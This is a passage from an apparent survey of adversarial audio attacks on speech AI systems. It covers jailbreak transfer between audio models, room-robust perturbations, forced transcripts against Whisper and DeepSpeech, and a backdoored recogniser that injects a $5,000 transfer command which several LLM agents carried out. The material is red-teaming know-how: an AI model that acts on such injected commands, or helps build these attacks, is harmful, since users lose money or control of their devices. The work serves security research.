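On one Mistral-based model, attacks computed on the other three models succeeded 14% to 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for random noise. On the two models based on Flan-T5, transferred attacks never succeeded more than 6% of the time. A shared encoder was therefore not enough for reliable transfer, at least for perturbations optimised through the whole model. Peri and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it worked, which may have left the perturbation only just strong enough for the model it was computed on. Even on the same model,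 a perturbation made for one question did no better than noise when they added it to another.

Perturbations computed on other models succeeded against SpeechGPT, which another group had built, on 6% and 10% of recordings, depending on the model used. Random noise had succeeded on 20% to 22%, but with three tries per recording. If those tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% or 8% of the time, so the transferred perturbations were probably about as effective as noise.

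The AudioHijack trials, published in 2026, were more successful. Chen and colleagues used open models to compute recordings, then sent them to three models that Microsoft and Mistral AI offer as online services. Two of these were near-identical to the open models. The third, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder as the open Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

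| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft), near-identical | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral), near-identical | Voxtral-Small (Mistral), different language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the audio is empty | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusal | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False statement | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change of persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

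The average is 75% for Phi-4-Multimodal, 72% for Voxtral-Mini and 45% for Voxtral-Small. Chen and colleagues selected 50 attempts per misbehaviour that had already worked on the open model, so these figures are the share of those attacks that kept working. An attacker who couldn't check the recordings first would succeed somewhat less often.

About a quarter of the attacks failed even on the near-identical models. One likely reason is that the services describe the available tools to the model in a format that Chen and colleagues didn't know. Randomness in the models' word choice could explain other failures.

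The Voxtral-Small results are the closest thing to a test of the shared-encoder risk on a commercial service. Changing the language model made the attack much less successful, but it still worked in more than a third of attempts for every misbehaviour except phishing, which requires an exact link. The encoder-only attack might do better here because it isn't fitted to the smaller language model, but Ziv and colleagues didn't try it on Voxtral.

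These rates are well above SpeechGuard's, but the tasks differed. AudioHijack's perturbations were much louder and already worked with many requests before the transfer. Most of the target responses were also short and harmless in themselves, so the attack had less safety training to overcome. Chen and colleagues describe transfer between model families as still insufficient. They reported the weaknesses to both companies.

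### With an unrelated model

AUDIOJAILBREAK reports the broadest transfer test for audio. Chen and colleagues computed jailbreaks on each of eight open models and tried them on the others, plus two models that use audio tokens, with ten tries per recording. The table shows the range of results for six of the targets across the models used to compute the attack.

| Target model | Share of all tries that succeeded | Share of requests with at least one success in ten tries |
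|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0–2% | 0–4% |
| LLaSM | 0–3% | 3–15% |
| SpeechGPT | 1–5% | 9–21% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 11–29% | 11–29% |
| Mini-Omni | 11–20% | 35–58% |
| SALMONN | 10–37% | 33–100% |

The 100% for SALMONN probably covers only three requests. Chen and colleagues left out requests that a model answered without any attack, which excluded most of them for SALMONN, and its scores in the last column are all multiples of a third. Qwen2-Audio's scores are consistent with a full set of 50 requests, and almost none of the attacks transferred to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers trained it on private data.

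They don't report how often random noise would have succeeded on the same models. SpeechGuard's results on SpeechGPT make this omission important, particularly for models that already refuse few requests. The low rates may therefore include many successes that didn't depend on the gradient.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty with images. Their large study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested images optimised to work with many requests, and the images rarely transferred to other models. Transfer was partly successful between models that started from the same weights and differed only in some later training. But it failed, even from the same starting weights, when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two. They concluded that the way image features enter the language model matters a great deal.

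They also suggested that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. With so many pixels to adjust, it can find a pattern that exploits accidental details of one model, and optimising the image against several models at once may not constrain it enough. A recording offers similar freedom because it contains many audio samples.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that do transfer between models. It attributes earlier failures to the usual loss, which rewards exact target words and changes too abruptly from one image to the next, so the optimiser settles on an image that works only on the model used to create it. The newer attack restricts which changes the image may contain, bases the reward on the target's meaning and adds a loss based on the model's attention. These changes make the loss smoother, and the images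 transfer much better.

So the 2024 result was due at least as much to the attacks of the time as to the models' robustness. The same could be true for audio. AudioHijack's echo and attention penalty are similar restrictions, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether they improve transfer.

### With only the interface

OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio was the hardest target in AUDIOJAILBREAK because Chen and colleagues had neither its weights nor a related model with public weights. They computed jailbreaks on eight open models, but none worked on GPT-4o-Audio when they wrote the whole request. They attribute this to safety training and input and output filters.

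They had more success with a sound added after an ordinary question, meant to make the model refuse rudely. It worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, again depending on the model used to compute the sound. If the tries were independent, the success rate per try would be only about 1% to 4%.

It is also uncertain how much the perturbation contributed. The sound included a spoken order to give the rude reply, and GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have just followed it. Elsewhere in the study, Chen and colleagues found that some of their starting sounds worked without a perturbation. A fair test would compare the perturbed sound with the same order read aloud without a perturbation.

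GPT-4o dates from 2024, well before GPT-Live, so these figures are weak evidence about the current product. Yu and colleagues later tested AdvWave on GPT-4o Realtime and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare it with their own method, which tells a story in an expressive voice. Their method outperformed AdvWave by 5% to 11% on both models and all three sets of requests. Both models are also out of date, and neither study covers GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

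An attacker can in principle estimate a gradient through an interface by sending many slightly different recordings. Peri and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and that a provider can limit the number of queries. Simpler methods need no gradient. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* compared several of them on ten open models, using only the models' interfaces. Requests read aloud unchanged succeeded 7% of the time, and requests wrapped in a story succeeded 38% of the time. Varying the voice's accent, emotion, speed and other qualities raised the rate to 46%, counting a request as successful if any version worked. For someone without access to the weights, a story or a change of voice currently looks like a better choice than a perturbation computed on an unrelated model.

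### Why a room spoils the perturbation

All the attacks so far in this section reached the model as sound files. A loudspeaker and a microphone alter the sound, and a perturbation depends on small changes to the audio arriving in the right places.

Echo causes much of the damage. A real room adds weaker, delayed copies of the sound, as AudioHijack's artificial echo does, but here the attacker doesn't know how strong or how late they will be. Suppose the attacker raises one reading by 0.001 and lowers another, 400 readings later, by the same amount. At 16,000 readings a second, the two are 25 milliseconds apart. A reflection that travels about 8.6 metres farther than the direct sound arrives 25 milliseconds after it. If the reflection has 60% of the original strength, it adds 0.0006 to the second reading, so the change there shrinks from −0.001 to −0.0004. A real room produces many such copies,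 which can cancel or reverse the attacker's changes.

Speech survives because its information is spread over longer and stronger patterns. A perturbation is much more delicate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for example, one lost nearly all its effect on HuBERT when they shifted it in time relative to the speech.

Loudspeakers and microphones also distort the perturbation by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, and background noise adds random changes. Compression then removes detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which tends to include a quiet perturbation. Converting audio to 8,000 readings a second, as is common in telephony, removes everything above 4,000 hertz. In tests on files, WhisperInject remained effective after AAC compression and after moderate noise. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports larger losses in effectiveness on the Qwen models from MP3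 compression and from conversion to 8,000 readings a second.

### Practising in simulated rooms

The remedy resembles the one for unknown requests. At each step, the attacker passes the altered sound through several simulated rooms and lowers the average loss:

L(δ) = (1/M) × Σᵢ loss of the model on (x + δ) as heard in room i

A room impulse response describes a room by the strength of its echo at each delay. It depends on the room's size and surfaces and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues draw five of these responses at random for each step.

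Suppose one change to the sound lowers the loss by 3 in one room but raises it by 2 in another, while a second change lowers it by 1 in both. An attacker who optimised only for the first room would choose the first change, but one who averaged the loss over both rooms would choose the second, because it lowers the average by 1 rather than 0.5. With enough rooms in the average, the attacker can hope that the result also works in a room that wasn't included.

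Chen and colleagues tested this in a room of 10 by 4 metres, with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and conversation and traffic outside. They played the sounds from a smart speaker, recorded them on an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen-Audio. The rates again count at least one success in ten tries:

- When the attacker wrote the whole request and the speaker stood 2 metres from the phone, 88% of the jailbreaks worked.
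- When one speaker played a user's question and another added the attacker's sound, both a metre away on opposite sides of the phone, the attack always worked.
- With both speakers on the same side, at an angle of 60 degrees, the rate was 70%.

When the added sound was optimized without simulated rooms, it never worked in either position, even though Chen and colleagues had set no limit on its loudness. Greater loudness therefore can't replace the simulated rooms. They contrast this with earlier attacks on speaker-recognition systems, where a stronger perturbation was often enough. Jailbreaks that used ordinary speech to tell a fictional story worked about as well through a loudspeaker as from a file.

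The added sound also has to play at the right moment. Chen and colleagues built a device that detects the end of the user's speech and starts the attacker's sound 25 milliseconds later on average. In tests on audio files, delays of up to 100 milliseconds made almost no difference.

They then placed the two speakers on opposite sides again and varied the distance, this time with eight models:

| Distance | Share of all tries that succeeded | At least one success in ten tries |
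|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 78% at 1 metre to 37% at 3 metres. The first column of results applies to an attacker with only one chance. Anyone in the room could have heard the instruction, because the test audio contained it as audible speech. Chen and colleagues did not include their disguised versions, such as altered music, in the playback tests.

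### A wake phrase from a laptop

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker whose noise wakes a stranger's assistant with a phrase such as "Hey Qwen" and then gives it a command. They used full access to Qwen2-Audio to compute four-second sounds, played them through an HP Chromebook's speaker and gave the recordings to the model.

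The researchers varied the sound at random during optimisation so that the attack couldn't depend on exact values. One variation, adding random noise at each step, raised the success rate above the 70% they got without it. Simulated rooms work on the same principle, but noise imitates a different part of the distortion.

These sounds could be loud. The limit on each reading was 0.1, which is five times the limit in Ziv and colleagues' attack and slightly above the 0.09 typical of speech. People nearby would probably notice a noise that loud, even if they couldn't tell what it was for. An attacker might accept this in a busy public place, where one sound could also reach several people's devices.

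In both loudspeaker studies, the researchers recorded the played sound and passed the recording to an open model. A commercial assistant may also suppress noise and echo before the audio reaches its model, which could weaken or remove the perturbation. To attack GPT-Live from across a room, someone would need a sound that was computed on a different model and still worked after both the room's echo and this processing. The GPT-4o-Audio trials and the playback tests each covered only some of these conditions.

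## What can the same methods do to a cascaded pipeline?

In a cascaded pipeline, adversarial audio can affect the answer only by changing the transcript, so it cannot steer the language model directly in the way AudioHijack does. But an attacker who controls the transcript can send the language model text that appears to come from the user. Researchers have made speech recognisers output chosen transcripts since 2018, although recent attacks on current recognisers have mostly produced garbled or missing text.

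### What passes through the transcript

Let A be the audio, T the transcript and R the language model's response. The language model never receives A, so once T is fixed, nothing else about the sound can change R:

P(R | A) = Σ_T P(T | A) × P(R | T)

The recogniser determines the first factor and the language model the second. The sum is an average of the values P(R | T), with weights that add up to 1, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

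P(R | A) ≤ the largest P(R | T) for any transcript T

If two recordings both give the transcript "Set a timer for ten minutes", the language model receives the same input, even if one contains a perturbation. No recording can therefore make a response more likely than the best possible typed text would.

A cascaded pipeline has far fewer possible transcripts than possible audio inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that picks one of 28 symbols (a letter, a space or a blank) 50 times a second. Ten seconds of audio therefore allow at most 28^500 transcripts, or about 10^724, compared with roughly 10^290,000 slightly altered versions of a ten-second recording. But an attacker needs only one transcript, and the possible transcripts still include every spoken command of ordinary length.

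The inequality matters more to some attackers than to others. A user who wants a jailbreak can usually say the words aloud, so a perturbation adds little unless the text is unpronounceable or someone is listening. A third party can't type into the user's session, but can insert text into it by forcing a transcript.

### Where the gradient stops

A recogniser assigns a probability to every possible next token and, in the simplest case, outputs the most probable one. If the probabilities are 0.60 for "ten" and 0.35 for "two", a perturbation that changes them to 0.50 and 0.45 does not change the transcript. The language model receives the same text, so the gradient at the waveform is zero, as with the rounding step in models that use audio tokens.

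The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing the transcript first. If t* is the sentence that the recogniser should write, x the recording and δ the perturbation, the loss is

L(δ) = −log P(t* | x + δ)

This loss involves only the recogniser, and it changes smoothly because it uses the recogniser's probabilities rather than the words it picks. AdvWave divides its task in a similar way but has to search for a useful sequence of audio tokens, whereas someone attacking a cascade can write "Cancel my timer" as the target text.

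The attacker also doesn't need the language model's weights. If a company attaches the public Whisper recogniser to a private language model, the attacker can compute the perturbation on Whisper and rely on the language model to understand the plain English transcript. The perturbation would still produce the same transcript if the company replaced the language model, but it might not if the company replaced the recogniser.

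### Three ways to get a timer wrong

If a user says "Set a timer for ten minutes", a recogniser that mishears at random might write "Set a time for tin minutes". The attacker does not control which mistakes it makes, and the language model may still work out what the user meant. Billa compared two cascades with the same language model, one using the large version of Whisper and the other the less accurate small version. On tasks that depend only on the words, their agreement was 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so ordinary recognition errors rarely changed the answer.

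An error in an important word can still do harm. In one of Billa's examples, the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives similar examples from spoken commands in loud noise, where errors in key words made the language model misinterpret them. An attack can also make the whole transcript useless to the language model. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home", and Whisper's large model output text about the Olympics and a "free world home", then repeated "have fun watching people?" several times. With random noise instead, the only error was "blooming" for "roaming".

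If the attack deletes all the speech from the transcript, the language model has no sign that anyone spoke, and a requested timer never starts. Partial deletion can be worse, because the model may act on what is left. For example, deleting the first word of "Don't cancel the timer" leaves a valid command with the opposite meaning.

When the attacker chooses the sentence, the recogniser outputs "Cancel my timer" and the language model carries out the command. A developer's accuracy statistics would include this as an ordinary transcription error, with a word error rate no higher than that of harmless gibberish. But the language model receives the sentence as a clear instruction from the user, so carrying it out is correct behaviour.

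### Chosen transcripts and universal perturbations

Before Carlini and Wagner's work, the best attack of this kind could only make a recogniser write phrases that sounded similar to the original. They removed that restriction by computing the gradient from DeepSpeech's output back to the waveform, including through the step that converts sound into frequencies. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and every attempt made DeepSpeech output the target transcript exactly.

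The perturbation's peak averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording's, or about 3% of its amplitude. Each extra character in the target text added about 0.1 decibels. The attack could produce the maximum of 50 characters a second, so that a short clip was transcribed as a long text, but this raised the average to −18 decibels, or about 13%. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, at an average of −20 decibels. Another version made DeepSpeech output no text.

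The way a recogniser picks its words can strongly affect whether an attack works. If the target is "ABCD" and the output is already "ABCX", the ordinary loss still rewards making the A more certain. Carlini and Wagner wrote a loss that ignores letters that are already right, which lowered the average perturbation to −38 decibels. However, these quieter perturbations worked reliably only when DeepSpeech took the most probable symbol at each moment. When it compared several candidate sentences before choosing, the output moved towards the target but often missed it.

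Each of these recordings took about an hour to compute on one graphics card, and the attacker needed the whole recording in advance. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for one perturbation that works on any speech. They went through 5,000 recordings one at a time, adding to the perturbation whenever DeepSpeech still transcribed a recording too accurately. The final perturbation succeeded on 89% of new recordings at about −32 decibels, and random noise with the same peak was far less effective. It also succeeded 42% of the time on a recogniser based on WaveNet, which is built differently from DeepSpeech.

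The goal was easier, though. Neekhara and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one exceeded half the original's length. This attack could garble the timer request but not replace it with another command.

### Why the recogniser's design matters

Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, combined the two goals by looking for one sound that makes a recogniser output "thank you" whatever the speaker says. The Google team compared three recogniser designs with nearly identical encoders.

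A CTC model, such as DeepSpeech, makes a separate prediction for each short stretch of sound. To get the transcript, the system merges repeated symbols and removes blanks. With "–" for a blank, "t t e – n n" becomes "ten", and so does "t e e n – –". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the sequences that reduce to it:

P(phrase) = Σ over sequences π of P(π₁ | x) × P(π₂ | x) × … × P(πₙ | x)

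A Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS) model writes its transcript one piece at a time. For each piece, it weights all the stretches of the recording to determine how much to use each one. It stops when it outputs an end token, which can happen before it has used the whole recording. The third design, RNN-T, must process the audio in order and can transcribe speech while it is still arriving.

Lu and colleagues computed a four-second sound for each model and either laid it over the speech or played it before the speech. The ranges below cover two sets of audiobook recordings.

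| Design | Wrote "thank you", sound over the speech | Wrote "thank you", sound before the speech |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99–100% | 99.9% |
| RNN-T | 2–3% | 36–38% |
| CTC | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The LAS model's attention stayed on the added sound at the beginning of the recording, and the model output "thank you" and then the end token without transcribing the rest. A CTC model can't skip any of the audio, so clean speech after the first four seconds still adds letters to the transcript.

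The CTC model's resistance was specific to attacks in which one fixed sound has to produce one fixed sentence. Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, also a CTC model, when they could alter the whole of a known recording. Lu and colleagues also tried universal perturbations meant only to cause errors, and these damaged the CTC model most. On the easier set of recordings, its word error rate rose to 106%, compared with 88% for RNN-T and 76% for LAS.

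Even on LAS, the sentence had to be short. The sound worked on 67% to 72% of recordings for "to be or not to be", but on only about 2% when the target continued with "that is the question". A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never worked. Rare words were also harder, since "carpe diem" needed a much louder sound than "thank you". The models were small, and a better optimiser might reach longer targets. However, Lu and colleagues set almost no limit on loudness, so a listener would probably notice the sound.

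### Silencing, redirecting and dictating to Whisper

Whisper, like LAS, has a decoder that generates one token at a time, can draw on any part of the recording and stops when it generates an end token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) exploited this stopping rule with a universal sound that makes the end token the most likely first token. The 0.64-second sound is quieter than typical speech and is added to the start of the recording.

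The researchers computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest to medium. Each sound silenced its model on more than 97% of new recordings, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The sounds often worked on other speech datasets and on translation as well. By comparison, 0.64 seconds of adversarial audio was never enough to silence the end-to-end model Qwen2-Audio in the Cambridge experiments.

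The failures were mostly long recordings. On the smallest multilingual model, the normal transcripts of recordings that escaped silencing averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for the others. The sound still cut those transcripts to 11 words. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) studies partial suppression as a goal in itself, as part of an effort to make such attacks less noticeable. A transcript with a few missing words may also attract less suspicion than an empty one.

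*Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) shows that an attacker can change the task Whisper performs. An application uses a special token to set whether Whisper transcribes speech in its original language or translates it into English. The attacker can't change this token, but can search for a sound that makes the English translation likely even when the token is set to transcribe. With French speech, a faint 0.64-second sound produced English about 43% of the time, a louder one of the same length 62%, and a very loud one of about five seconds 98%.

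Whisper almost always wrote a recording's transcript entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger adversarial sound only raised the share of recordings that switched to English. In a cascade, after a switch, a French speaker's request would reach the language model in English, perhaps with translation errors, and the model might reply in English.

Neither attack lets the attacker choose a sentence for the system to transcribe, but Olivier and Raj (2022) did this in *There is more than one kind of robustness* with a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's method. The original method had trouble with Whisper because the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The target was a fixed command to open a website, and the transcript had to match it exactly.

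The attack succeeded on 53% (9 of 17) to 100% of recordings, depending on the model. On the largest model it succeeded on 82% (14 of 17), at an average signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 27 decibels. These results show that the attack is possible on every size of Whisper, but 17 recordings are too few to rank the models. Each perturbation was computed for a single recording, which took about 25 minutes on the medium model.

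Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack may be a universal alternative, since the model they attacked, Qwen2-Audio, uses Whisper's encoder. If the altered features are close enough to those of the spoken phrase, Whisper's decoder should output the phrase too. But they didn't test Whisper, and further training may have changed Qwen2-Audio's copy of the encoder.

### Robustness to noise is a poor guide

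Whisper handles noise unusually well, but this advantage almost disappeared under adversarial attack when Olivier and Raj compared its small model with another transformer recogniser of similar size and accuracy. With white noise as strong as the speech, Whisper's word error rate was 52% and the other model's was 89%. With an adversarial perturbation at 40 decibels, the rates were 62% and 63%.

Whisper's largest model did better on both tests, but the contrast between noise and attack was just as sharp. White noise as strong as the speech raised its word error rate from 1.6% to 33%, and the adversarial perturbation, with a ten-thousandth of that energy, raised it to 34%.

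*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison across many more recognisers and disturbances. It includes 114 kinds of digital disturbance, among them street noise, echo, filters, speed changes and two kinds of adversarial attack, along with real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. One attack computes a new perturbation for each recording, and the other uses the same perturbation for all of them. The table gives the average rise in word error rate, in percentage points, for six of the English recognisers.

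| Recogniser | Ordinary disturbances (adjusted for difficulty) | Attack on each recording | One perturbation for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13 | 54 | 6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 15 | 69 | 11 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1 billion parameters | 16 | 71 | 8 |
| Canary | 18 | 62 | 15 |
| Whisper base | 34 | 89 | 3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42 | 31 | 17 |

The scores in the first column are adjusted for how badly each disturbance degrades the sound, so they can only be compared with each other. The ranking of the models changes from column to column. The large version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from 2020, did worst of these six on ordinary disturbances and against the universal perturbation, but best against attacks on individual recordings. Whisper base did best against the universal perturbation.

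Across the nine English recognisers in Shah and colleagues' main table, the rank correlation between results on ordinary disturbances and results on individual attacks is about −0.3, where +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only nine models, this isn't evidence of a real negative relationship, but it does mean that a company can't use a noise test to choose a recogniser that resists attack.

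Model type and size are also poor predictors of resistance to attack. CTC models as a group had the smallest error increases under attack, yet Parakeet's CTC version had one of the largest. Larger models tended to resist attacks better than smaller ones, but the two Whisper models fit this pattern only for attacks on individual recordings, not for the universal perturbation. Some differences may also reflect how well the optimiser suits each model.

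### Recent attacks on recognisers

Recent work has concentrated on two practical obstacles: the attacker may not have the recogniser's weights and may not know what the user is about to say. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the first by changing the voice instead of adding noise. A speech encoder called WavLM turns the recording into features. The attacker alters these features within a limit, and a network called a vocoder turns them back into speech. The gradient runs from Whisper's small model through the vocoder to the features.

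The idea is that features describe sounds such as vowels and consonants, which every recogniser has to use, while a change to individual readings may exploit a quirk of one model. Liao and colleagues computed the attack only on Whisper small, where it produced a word error rate of 75%. The same recordings produced rates of 53% on Whisper large, and 40% and 42% on CTC recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which have different encoders and generate text differently. The limit on the features doesn't directly cap how much the waveform changes, so these recordings are hard to compare with faint added noise.

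In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack live speech and sort attacks by what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner's attacker has the complete recording, which is impossible during a conversation, while a universal perturbation uses no information about the speech. A live attacker is in between, having heard only the start of the sentence.

Xie and colleagues use a language model to fill the gap. Their system records one to four seconds of speech, transcribes it and uses Llama 3 8B to predict the next words. A small network then uses the recorded audio and the predicted text to generate a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows. In the timer example, "Set a timer for" is enough to predict that a number will come next. Generating the perturbation takes 0.6 seconds on average, which is fast enough for live use.

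On wav2vec 2.0, the best version raised the word error rate from 2% to 36% at 20 decibels, about three times the effect of the previous best live attack. Predicting the words added up to 20 percentage points over using the sound alone. Whenever Xie and colleagues allowed no delay before the perturbation began, the attack also did better than a standard gradient attack that had the complete recording. More information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the standard attack probably stopped well short of the best perturbation.

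Both of these attacks, like Zhang and colleagues', aim to cause errors rather than produce a chosen sentence. A chosen sentence is likely to transfer less well because it has to be transcribed almost word for word, whereas a transcript can be garbled in many ways. In a live attack, it would also have to replace words that the attacker has only guessed. A third party without access to the recogniser can therefore more plausibly stop the timer from working than cancel it.

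### What a forced sentence still has to get past

A forced transcript faces the same defenses as any typed prompt. If the attacker wants dangerous information, the language model's safety training applies in full, and the developer can run a text filter before the model answers. Neither defense helps much against a transcript like "Cancel my timer", which is a normal request.

Jailbreak text that depends on strange wording also needs the recogniser to transcribe that wording accurately. For AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues converted text jailbreaks to speech and tested them on a cascade called FunAudioLLM. The ones written by people in ordinary language still worked. The optimised one failed because its punctuation was lost in speech and the recogniser didn't reproduce its invented words.

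An attacker with the recogniser's gradient could optimise the sound until the recogniser output the invented words, without having to pronounce the text, provided its vocabulary could spell them. DeepSpeech's vocabulary has no punctuation marks, so no sound could make it output any. A recogniser with a larger vocabulary could output them, but Lu and colleagues' results with rare and long targets suggest that this would be difficult with a universal sound.

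The transcription step doesn't always help the defender. When Chen and colleagues gave FunAudioLLM harmful requests without any jailbreak, it complied more often with the spoken versions than with the typed ones. They suggest that small errors from the speech generator and recogniser made the language model's safety training less effective. A slightly misspelled request may still be clear enough to answer while looking less like the requests the model learned to refuse.

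The attack's success also depends on how the application presents the transcript to the language model. When a user asks for a summary of a meeting, the developer can mark the transcript as material to summarise, so a planted command works only if the model treats it as an instruction anyway. The attacker doesn't face this obstacle when the application passes the transcript to the model as the user's own message.

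Krčo and colleagues tested the second case by retraining Whisper's medium model rather than using adversarial audio. They trained it to end the transcript with an instruction to transfer $5,000 whenever one particular person spoke. The model added the instruction to transcripts of 93% of that person's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. They then passed the altered transcripts to four language models that could make transfers in a simulated bank.

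| Language model | Made the transfer after receiving the instruction |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 82% |

The GPT-4o figure is especially uncertain because it varied widely between three versions of the retrained recogniser. The language models didn't always follow the instruction, even though it appeared in the user's message. It may have looked out of place after an unrelated sentence, in which case an attacker who replaced the whole transcript could do better.

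For adversarial audio, the chance of a wrong action is the chance that the recogniser transcribes the attacker's sentence multiplied by the chance that the language model acts on it. Olivier and Raj got Whisper's medium model to transcribe their command in 11 of 17 attempts, or 65%. Multiplying that by Krčo and colleagues' figures for the language model gives a 31% to 53% chance of a wrong action. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different commands, and longer commands are harder to force. It also assumes that the attacker has Whisper's weights and time to prepare each recording. Still, the chance is high enough that a developer shouldn't rely on the transcript alone to prevent unauthorised payments.

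### What the written record can show

A cascade can store the exact text its language model received. If an assistant cancels a timer by mistake, a developer can run the language model again on the same transcript and find which component was at fault. Billa used transcripts this way to study news stories that a cascade and a matching end-to-end model had both put in the same wrong category. In 81% of cases the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's reasoning.

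The log is much less useful when the recogniser was fooled. It then contains "Cancel my timer", as it would if the user had said that, and nothing in the text would lead a filter or a human reviewer to flag it. If the developer kept the recording, a reviewer can hear the user ask for ten minutes and conclude that the transcript is wrong. They would have to examine the sound or the recogniser to find out whether an attack or an ordinary error was responsible.

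Even the audio contains no evidence of the attack with Krčo and colleagues' retrained recogniser, because the trigger is a person's normal voice. Another version of their backdoor only added or removed a "not" in the target's sentences, and it made the intended change in 35% of the recordings where one was possible. A reviewer reading the altered transcripts would find fluent sentences that mean the opposite of what was said.

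Deleting speech leaves even less evidence, because an empty transcript looks the same whether the user was silent or an attacker muted the recogniser. Raina and colleagues point out that people could use their sound to get hateful recordings past a moderation system that checks transcripts. They also suggest a benign use, protecting private speech from unwanted transcription.

Attacks on recognisers can also matter for products such as GPT-Live, which answers directly from the audio, but a developer's software may act on the transcript. If a perturbation fooled only the recogniser, the assistant could confirm a ten-minute timer aloud while the software cancelled it.

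## Is the difference really due to the architecture?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference between the two designs comes from the cascade's use of a transcript. The cascades and end-to-end models that researchers have attacked also differ in their language models, audio encoders and safety training, and any of these could explain a gap in success rates. The cascade was the weaker system against one simple kind of attack.

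### Jailbreaks read aloud

The simple attack was a text jailbreak read aloud by a speech generator. For AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues tested five such jailbreaks with 50 harmful requests on one cascade (FunAudioLLM) and three end-to-end models (Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT). All four systems also accept typed text, so the team tested each prompt as both speech and text. A request counted as a success if at least one of ten tries worked. The end-to-end columns below are averages over the three models.

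| Form of the request | Cascade, typed | Cascade, spoken | End-to-end, typed | End-to-end, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 24% | 15% | 13% |
| Request nested inside a story | 96% | 92% | 51% | 21% |
| Persona that has no rules | 98% | 98% | 73% | 0% |
| Examples of a model complying | 68% | 96% | 34% | 0% |
| Translation into another language | 100% | 82% | 34% | 1% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 49% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

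Across the five jailbreaks, average end-to-end compliance fell from 42.7% when the prompts were typed to 9.1% when they were spoken, which is lower than for the plain question read aloud. The cascade complied with 77% of the spoken jailbreaks.

This makes the two designs harder to rank. An accurate speech recogniser passes a spoken jailbreak to the language model almost intact. In a cascade, no recording can be more effective than the best typed prompt, but that limit offers little protection when typed jailbreaks already work nearly every time.

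The cascade garbled the optimised strings, which were mostly gibberish produced by an attack called GCG. About 7% of the text was punctuation, and when Chen and colleagues transcribed the spoken strings with Whisper's large model, the word error rate was 49%. The resulting transcripts worked less often than the plain spoken request.

The optimised string was no less effective when spoken to the end-to-end models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the missing transcription step, since these models don't have to turn a strange sound into a word. The gibberish may also have worked partly by disturbing the model, as random noise can. The spoken string did best on SpeechGPT, which random noise alone jailbroke on about a fifth of recordings in SpeechGuard.

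### Input length and the choice of language model

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of the jailbreaks in ordinary language to their length. Read aloud, these jailbreaks lasted between 41 and 136 seconds on average, which exceeds the 30-second limit of some encoders. SpeechGPT has a limit of 512 tokens, but the spoken jailbreaks needed about 1,200 to 4,100, eight to ten times as many as the same words in text. In one test, Qwen2-Audio answered a sample question in the jailbreak instead of the attacker's actual question.

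The results fit this explanation fairly well. The nested story was the shortest of the four and the only one that worked often on an end-to-end model, succeeding 58% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. It still ran past 30 seconds, so length can't be the whole explanation.

If length is the main reason, the end-to-end models' apparent strength has little to do with the lack of a transcript. A recogniser can transcribe a long recording in pieces and join the text, but developers can also build end-to-end models that accept longer recordings. The AudioHijack experiments later used ten-minute clips with Gemma-3n.

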